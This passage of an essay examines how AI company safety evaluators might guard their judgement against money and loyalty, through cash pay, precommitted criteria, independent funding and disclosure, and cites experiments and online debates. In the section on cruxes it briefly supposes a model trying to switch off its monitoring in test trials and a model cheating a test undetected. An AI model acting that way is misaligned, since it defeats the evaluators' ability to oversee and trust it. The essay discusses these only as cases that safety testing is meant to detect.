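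His other plans, such as keeping his spending low and staying in touch with people who have a variety of views about AI, protect his judgement without settling what he should conclude. They also don't depend on Parfit's theory of selves, because the justification is the same as for the cigarettes. Money and loyalty may cloud Ruth's judgement, so she can reasonably limit their influence while her judgement is still clear.

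If she does want to commit to a particular action, she could leave a way out that requires more than her own change of heart. The Russian could have told his wife to consent if he later learned something that would have persuaded him as a young man. Ruth could promise to resign after a certain kind of release unless two people outside the company, whom she names in advance, agree that the promise no longer makes sense.

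### Judging before you know what pays

The right precaution depends on which influence Ruth is worried about. The evidence varies a great deal, and the experiments mostly involved people who had nothing to do with AI safety.

| Measure | Meant to protect against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before learning what pays | Biased beliefs | Experiments support it |
| Writing down what would change your mind | Biased beliefs | Plausible, with indirect support |
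| Outside critics | Biased beliefs, pressure from colleagues | Some laboratory support |
| Cash pay, selling shares, living below one's income | Money | Plausible |
| Pledging shares to charity | Money | Plausible, but only a partial remedy |
| Recusal | Money, loyalty | Plausible |
| Rotation | Loyalty, slipping standards | Plausible, with indirect support |
| Independent funding | Money, loyalty | A field experiment in another industry supports it |
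| Disclosure | Outsiders trusting biased advice | Experiments give mixed results |

In *Bribing the Self*, a commission biased advisers more if they learned about it before assessing the investments. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) tested whether people would choose to assess first, in experiments with over 9,000 participants. Of these, 30% preferred to limit their own ability to distort their beliefs, while over 40% preferred to keep that ability, even if it cost them something. The participants included financial and legal professionals, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2020).

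The researchers also randomly chose which people got the arrangement they preferred. People who wanted to limit their bias could do so only if they got that arrangement, and the same was true of people who wanted room to distort their beliefs.

This gives employers a reason to make such a rule compulsory. If assessing first were optional, many people who would benefit from it would decline. Other people could also predict the effects of the two arrangements, so a manager wouldn't need unusual insight to see why the rule was useful.

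Ruth always knows that a release will benefit her company, so she can't easily assess a model without that knowledge. But the company could hide which results matter to it. It could give her test results from its new model, an older model and a competitor's model, with the names removed, and ask which models she would consider safe to release before telling her which is which. This might fail if she recognised the new model from the way it writes, and nobody has shown that it would work with safety evaluators, but it would be fairly easy to try.

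### Saying in advance what would change your mind

A crux is a belief that would change your mind if you learned it was wrong. In *What just happened?*, Ngo asks people in AI safety to say publicly when their cruxes have changed. He thinks that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance AI capabilities, its employees and others could have responded better when the company began advancing them. He prefers statements by individuals because no particular person is accountable for a group's statement.

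Before the next round of tests, Ruth could write that she will oppose the release if the model tries to switch off its monitoring in more than one in a thousand trials. She should also write down what would reassure her. Otherwise she would be committing to notice only bad news, and someone who wanted to stay worried could misuse her list just as easily.

She could also decide in advance how much evidence to look at. In the earlier example of useless safety studies, she favoured the release 75% of the time because she chose when to stop reading. If she commits to reading three studies and going with the majority, she will favour it 50% of the time. Her conclusion will still be no better than a coin toss, since the studies are useless, but it will no longer be biased towards the company.

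The closest evidence comes from registered reports, in which psychologists report success far less often than in ordinary papers. But the journal promises to publish a registered report before the results are in, which also removes the researcher's reason to want a particular result. Ruth's private list wouldn't remove that reason, and would mostly make it harder for her to forget what she used to think.

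However, written criteria go out of date. A new model might cheat in a way that Ruth's test can't detect, or the test might have a fault that makes safe models fail. She needs to be able to revise the list, preferably before she sees the next results and with a note explaining why. Ngo similarly says that readers should have more reason to trust that he hasn't been corrupted in the usual ways if he keeps to his published standard for what makes research valuable, or explains why he has changed it.

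An outside critic can help Ruth notice when an explanation is weak. The accountability research mentioned earlier suggests choosing someone she respects whose opinion she can't predict. The critic would also need to see enough of the test results to disagree about something specific, but companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold them from outsiders.

Friends can also help by asking why someone has dropped a commitment they once cared about. A contributor to an online discussion of altruism compared this to how evangelical Christians deal with what they call backsliding. They make a public commitment, form regular habits, spend time with other believers, and take aside anyone who seems to be slipping. The contributor had seen all of these work, though some had unpleasant side effects. Such methods would presumably also keep people loyal to a mistaken belief, so they suit a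 commitment to honesty better than a commitment to a particular estimate of the risk.

### Cash instead of shares

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash rather than shares. Nearly everyone at these companies receives much of their pay in shares, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build or release. If those people stop a release, their shares will probably lose value.

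Suppose Ruth has $2 million in shares, and blocking a release would cut their price by 20%. She would lose $400,000. The table shows what would happen under some other arrangements, ignoring tax.

| Arrangement | Ruth's loss | Loss to her chosen charities |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps all her shares | $400,000 | $0 |
| She sells three-quarters of them and keeps the cash | $100,000 | $0 |
| She pledges half of them to charity | $200,000 | $200,000 |
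| She pledges all of them to charity | $0 | $400,000 |
| The company has always paid her in cash | $0 | $0 |

Cash would remove this conflict of interest, but she would still depend on the company for her salary and might worry about annoying her manager. Nobody has run an experiment that pays some evaluators at AI companies in cash and others in shares. The experiments on commissions make the proposal plausible, but we don't know how much difference it would make.

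The cost of replacing evaluators' shares with cash depends heavily on who counts as an evaluator. One participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal put the pay of a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large AI company at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. At the middle of that range, replacing the shares with cash would cost about $28 million a year for 50 evaluators and nearly $570 million for a thousand employees. Paying cash only to the people who run the tests would be cheap, but the executives who can ignore the results would still hold shares.

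Evaluators might not want cash instead of shares, either. Anthropic's value more than quadrupled between the share sale planned in February 2026 and that November. An evaluator who had taken cash in February would have watched colleagues become several times richer, and might reasonably have preferred a different job. A company could offer extra cash to compensate, but nobody knows in advance how much would be fair.

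Some people think evaluators should hold shares. If Ruth tells her colleagues that a release is too dangerous, they may take her more seriously when she stands to lose as much as they do. They may also see her as one of them rather than an outsider sent to get in their way. Scholl replied that a company's response to a risk estimate shouldn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much money she is giving up. If it does, something is wrong with how the company manages risk. That is true, but Ruth may have to work at a company with this problem.

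Shares seem less useful for persuading the public. Outsiders often can't tell what is in a company's interest, and many suspect that even warnings of human extinction are advertising. They would more easily trust someone with no shares.

### The exchange with Carlsmith

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, Scholl asked him why he was comfortable accepting shares. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said it could bias people's beliefs and also give shareholders a plain reason to prefer something bad for the world. But he wasn't willing to turn down so much money casually. He wanted to be able to donate some of it, help his family, perhaps raise children, and pay for his own projects later.

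He decided to accept the shares for the time being and give them up later if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed. By then, though, he would be used to having them, and they might already have affected his judgement. It would have been easier to refuse them before they were his. But he didn't yet know how much influence he would have over decisions that affect the share price, and someone with little influence has less reason to give up the money.

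Carlsmith also distinguished several policies that people tend to confuse. A company could stop paying anyone in shares, or replace only its safety staff's shares with cash of the same value. It could also pay safety staff less than others, or leave it to them to refuse their shares. Either of the last two would give someone who cared about both safety and money more reason to take a job making AI more capable. Scholl's proposal doesn't have this problem, as long as the cash is worth as much as the shares.

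Another Anthropic employee in the exchange said that the value of their shares hardly ever came to mind when they argued for something that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The experiments support this, since the bargainers who knew about self-serving bias still thought they were immune to it.

However, the employee thought that friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a respected job distorted their views far more than the shares did. Even where they chose to live probably mattered about ten times as much as the shares, they thought. This is an informed guess, since nobody has measured these influences in safety researchers. If it is right, paying Ruth in cash would be worthwhile but would leave most of the bias in place.

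### Pledges, sales and savings

The same employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity. Such a pledge removes the personal gain from the shares it covers. But if Ruth pledges all her shares, blocking the release costs her chosen charities $400,000, and she presumably cares about their work. If she believes one of them can save a life for every $5,000, she might feel that blocking the release would lead to 80 deaths. That could weigh on her more heavily than losing money she would have spent on a bigger house, and she would find it easier to justify to herself approving the release for the charities' sake than for her own.

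An employer's matching scheme makes the effect larger. According to the employee, Anthropic has offered relatively early staff a three-to-one match on up to half their shares. Suppose Ruth pledges $1 million in shares on those terms and the company's match is also in shares. Her charities would expect $4 million, and a 20% fall in the share price would cost them $800,000, twice what Ruth herself stood to lose before she pledged.

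Even if the employee gave up her own shares, she might want the price to stay high because her colleagues intend to support the same causes. She thought their donations already provided about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially. This is a reason not to expect too much from changing one person's pay.

Ruth could avoid most of the problem by selling her shares and donating the cash before she has to judge the next release. Employees often have good reasons to wait, such as lower taxes, a bigger match or the chance that the price will rise, and sometimes they aren't allowed to sell. But as long as Ruth holds the shares, she has an interest in their price.

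A pledge isn't good evidence of someone's honesty, either. Ngo complains that people in AI safety, especially effective altruists, treat donations and personal sacrifices as signs that someone deserves trust. He mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who promised to give away his fortune and turned out to have committed an enormous fraud. Ngo would be more impressed by someone who criticises powerful people when few others do.

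Living below her income would make losing her job less frightening for Ruth, though it wouldn't change how much she loses when the price falls. Suppose she takes home $300,000 a year. If she spends $280,000 of it, after three years she has saved $60,000, enough to live on for about eleven weeks. If she spends $100,000, she has saved $600,000, enough for six years. She doesn't need anyone's permission to do this, and she gives up only the things she would have bought. Saving more seems very unlikely to make her judgement worse, though no experiment shows that it improves it.

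### Recusal, rotation and outside money

Recusal means stepping aside from a decision in which you have an interest. It works well for a judge whose cousin is on trial, because another judge can take over. In his government job, Christiano can likewise leave decisions about OpenAI to others. But if everybody at Ruth's company owns shares, anyone there who took over from her would have the same conflict. The company would have to pay a few qualified people only in cash or bring in someone from outside. Recusal can also remove the person who knows most, so it may be better for Ruth to explain the test results and let someone else make the recommendation.

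Rotating reviewers is meant to counter loyalty and gradual compromise more than the influence of money. Some studies of auditors found that their decisions got worse the longer they had worked with a client, though this doesn't prove that replacing them would help. A new reviewer would at least have no past approvals to defend. But a newcomer may need months to understand how the tests work, and AI models change so quickly that the company could be replacing reviewers just as they become useful. The company could keep Ruth on the team and rotate only the person who gives final approval.

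Independent funding has better support, from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories and reported the results in 2013. The auditors for this group got their assignments at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone else might recheck their measurements. They became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

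The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. Checking a factory's smoke is also easier than checking whether an AI system would misbehave in a situation nobody has thought of. Still, the experiment comes closer to a real test of a remedy than anything else here, because the auditors were professionals doing their ordinary work. AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let someone else decide who evaluates which model.

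Outside evaluators would need access to the models, and a company could obstruct evaluators it disliked. Outsiders could also lack knowledge that employees pick up every day. Whoever controls the fund has interests too. A fund supported mainly by donations from people who became rich through an AI company would not be very independent.

### Telling people about a conflict of interest

Disclosure is the easiest measure to adopt, since everyone can keep their money and their job. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* discusses an open letter that asks philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to the AI industry, as some journals already do. The letter quickly gathered more than 150 signatures. Its supporters hope disclosure will protect the integrity of research and help people trust it.

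Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In an experiment reported in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from people who had looked at them closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this inflated their advice more than those who didn't. Estimators who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough, and did worse than those who weren't told.

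The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected others to discount their advice. They may also have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once people had been warned. Ruth might similarly feel free to praise her company's safety record after adding a line about her shares at the bottom of the page. Her readers would know to discount her opinion, but they would have no good way to work out by how much.

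Later experiments found that disclosure works better under some conditions than others. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people who heard an adviser disclose a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing might seem like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when people learned of the conflict from someone else or could decide in private. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

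Disclosure seems most useful when people can still give up what they have to disclose. If a company let its evaluators choose between cash and shares and published each person's choice, some might take the cash to avoid the embarrassment of being seen to hold shares. But a notice that every employee owns shares would give nobody a reason to change anything.

Disclosure also makes it possible to compare groups, a benefit that experiments on single pieces of advice can't measure. To compare company-funded studies with others, for example, researchers need to know who paid for each one. If safety researchers disclosed their shares and their risk estimates, somebody could eventually check whether the two are correlated. A correlation wouldn't show that owning shares had changed anyone's mind, but outsiders would learn something about the people they are listening to.

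### Kulveit and Wentworth on resisting incentives

A researcher whose employer adopts none of these measures has to rely largely on resisting the incentives herself. In a 2026 discussion below Ngo's essay, two alignment researchers, Jan Kulveit and John Wentworth, disagreed about how realistic this is.

Kulveit began with his own research group's experience. At a retreat in early 2023, members discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them work things out before answering. They decided not to publish these ideas and went back to work on theory. Kulveit said that hardly anyone gives you credit for a step you didn't take. Over the next few years, the group had trouble raising money and keeping people, though its funding improved in 2026. If it had pursued the ideas, it might have grown sooner and made its members richer and better known.

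Wentworth accepted all this but thought Kulveit had lost sight of the stakes. Wentworth said he could very likely earn ten times his income by working on AI capabilities, but he would much rather not die. He thought struggling for funding was obviously better than taking a job that makes AI more likely to kill everyone. He granted that the obvious answer is sometimes wrong. But when people weigh up such a job without seeming to feel how bad the outcome would be, he suspects they are looking for an excuse to take it.

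Kulveit replied that most people can't keep this up in a healthy way. In his view, people don't have a clear boundary between what they want and what they believe, so their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful. They rarely decide to help kill everyone for money. Intelligent people go through the same shift but produce cleverer justifications.

He thinks that those who do hold out often let their fear of catastrophe overrule everything else they want, a little like people who avoid sex because they fear hell. He considers this unhealthy and a poor state of mind for original research. He estimated that he knew tens of people who could take the danger seriously without either problem. For everyone else, he would prefer to change the incentives so that doing the right thing doesn't require constant sacrifice.

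Wentworth agreed that this describes most people. Whenever he notices that he feels drawn towards conventional status, he treats the feeling as a warning of a trap. He thinks people who pursue status in the usual way mostly end up conforming and have less power than they expected. He said other people could learn this habit in principle, but they seem to need to learn it the hard way.

Neither Kulveit nor Wentworth offered systematic evidence. Kulveit's account of how beliefs shift fits the experiments on advisers and debaters well, but his view of the psychological harm comes from people he has met. Wentworth's example shows that some people can turn down a great deal of money, but not how many could. Someone whose beliefs had already shifted might also sincerely report that the warning still worked.

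Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's results give some support to both Wentworth and Kulveit. A large minority wanted protection from their own bias, so Wentworth isn't alone in wanting to resist. But those people also needed the right arrangement to act on that wish, which is closer to Kulveit's view. Choosing how to receive information in an experiment is much easier than giving up a career, so we shouldn't read too much into the percentages.

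Others in the discussion questioned whether resisting incentives has to feel like a sacrifice. One had quit a job to campaign for a pause in AI development and was living on very little money. After years of meditation and similar practices, the campaigner thought that friends with well-paid jobs were the ones making a sacrifice, but expected most people to need more than four years to reach that point. The campaigner also admitted that they might give up after long enough without money.

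Ngo said he was mainly trying to reach people who were already close to being able to resist incentives. He thinks that a few leaders who resist very well would make it easier for others, and that a small group with high standards can gain influence quickly. That may be a good plan for starting a new research community, but it is less useful to a company with hundreds of safety staff, who will have ordinary ambitions and mortgages to pay.

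### What changing the incentives would involve

Rewarding people for holding back is hard because anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet about it. One participant in the discussion suggested publishing a hash of the idea, a coded fingerprint that reveals nothing at the time but lets the person prove later what they had written. But most ideas don't work, and to show that theirs would have, the person might have to do much of the research they were trying to avoid. Another participant thought it would be easier to hold people responsible for causing harm than to reward them for not causing it.

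*The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood, Allison and colleagues, 2025) observes that publishing is supposed both to spread knowledge and to establish scientists' credentials, and that these goals often conflict. Registered reports reduce the conflict because an honest failure also counts as a publication, so scientists don't need unusual courage to report one.

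A company could do something similar by deciding Ruth's bonus and promotion before anyone knows whether her review will delay a release. Her managers could base the decision on whether she asked the right questions and tested the model thoroughly. Later, they could reward her for finding faults that others had missed, and count false alarms against her only if she had been careless. Thoroughness would be hard to measure, since a reviewer can always run more tests just to look thorough. But she would no longer have to risk her career to report an unwelcome result.

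Most of these changes need the approval of a company's leaders, who tend to own the most shares and have the most influence over releases. Employees can negotiate for cash pay or protected bonuses before they join, as Carlsmith did for his freedom to write, because they have more power to insist then than they will later. Governments could also require independent evaluators, so that a careful company would not put itself at a disadvantage by using them when its competitors did not.
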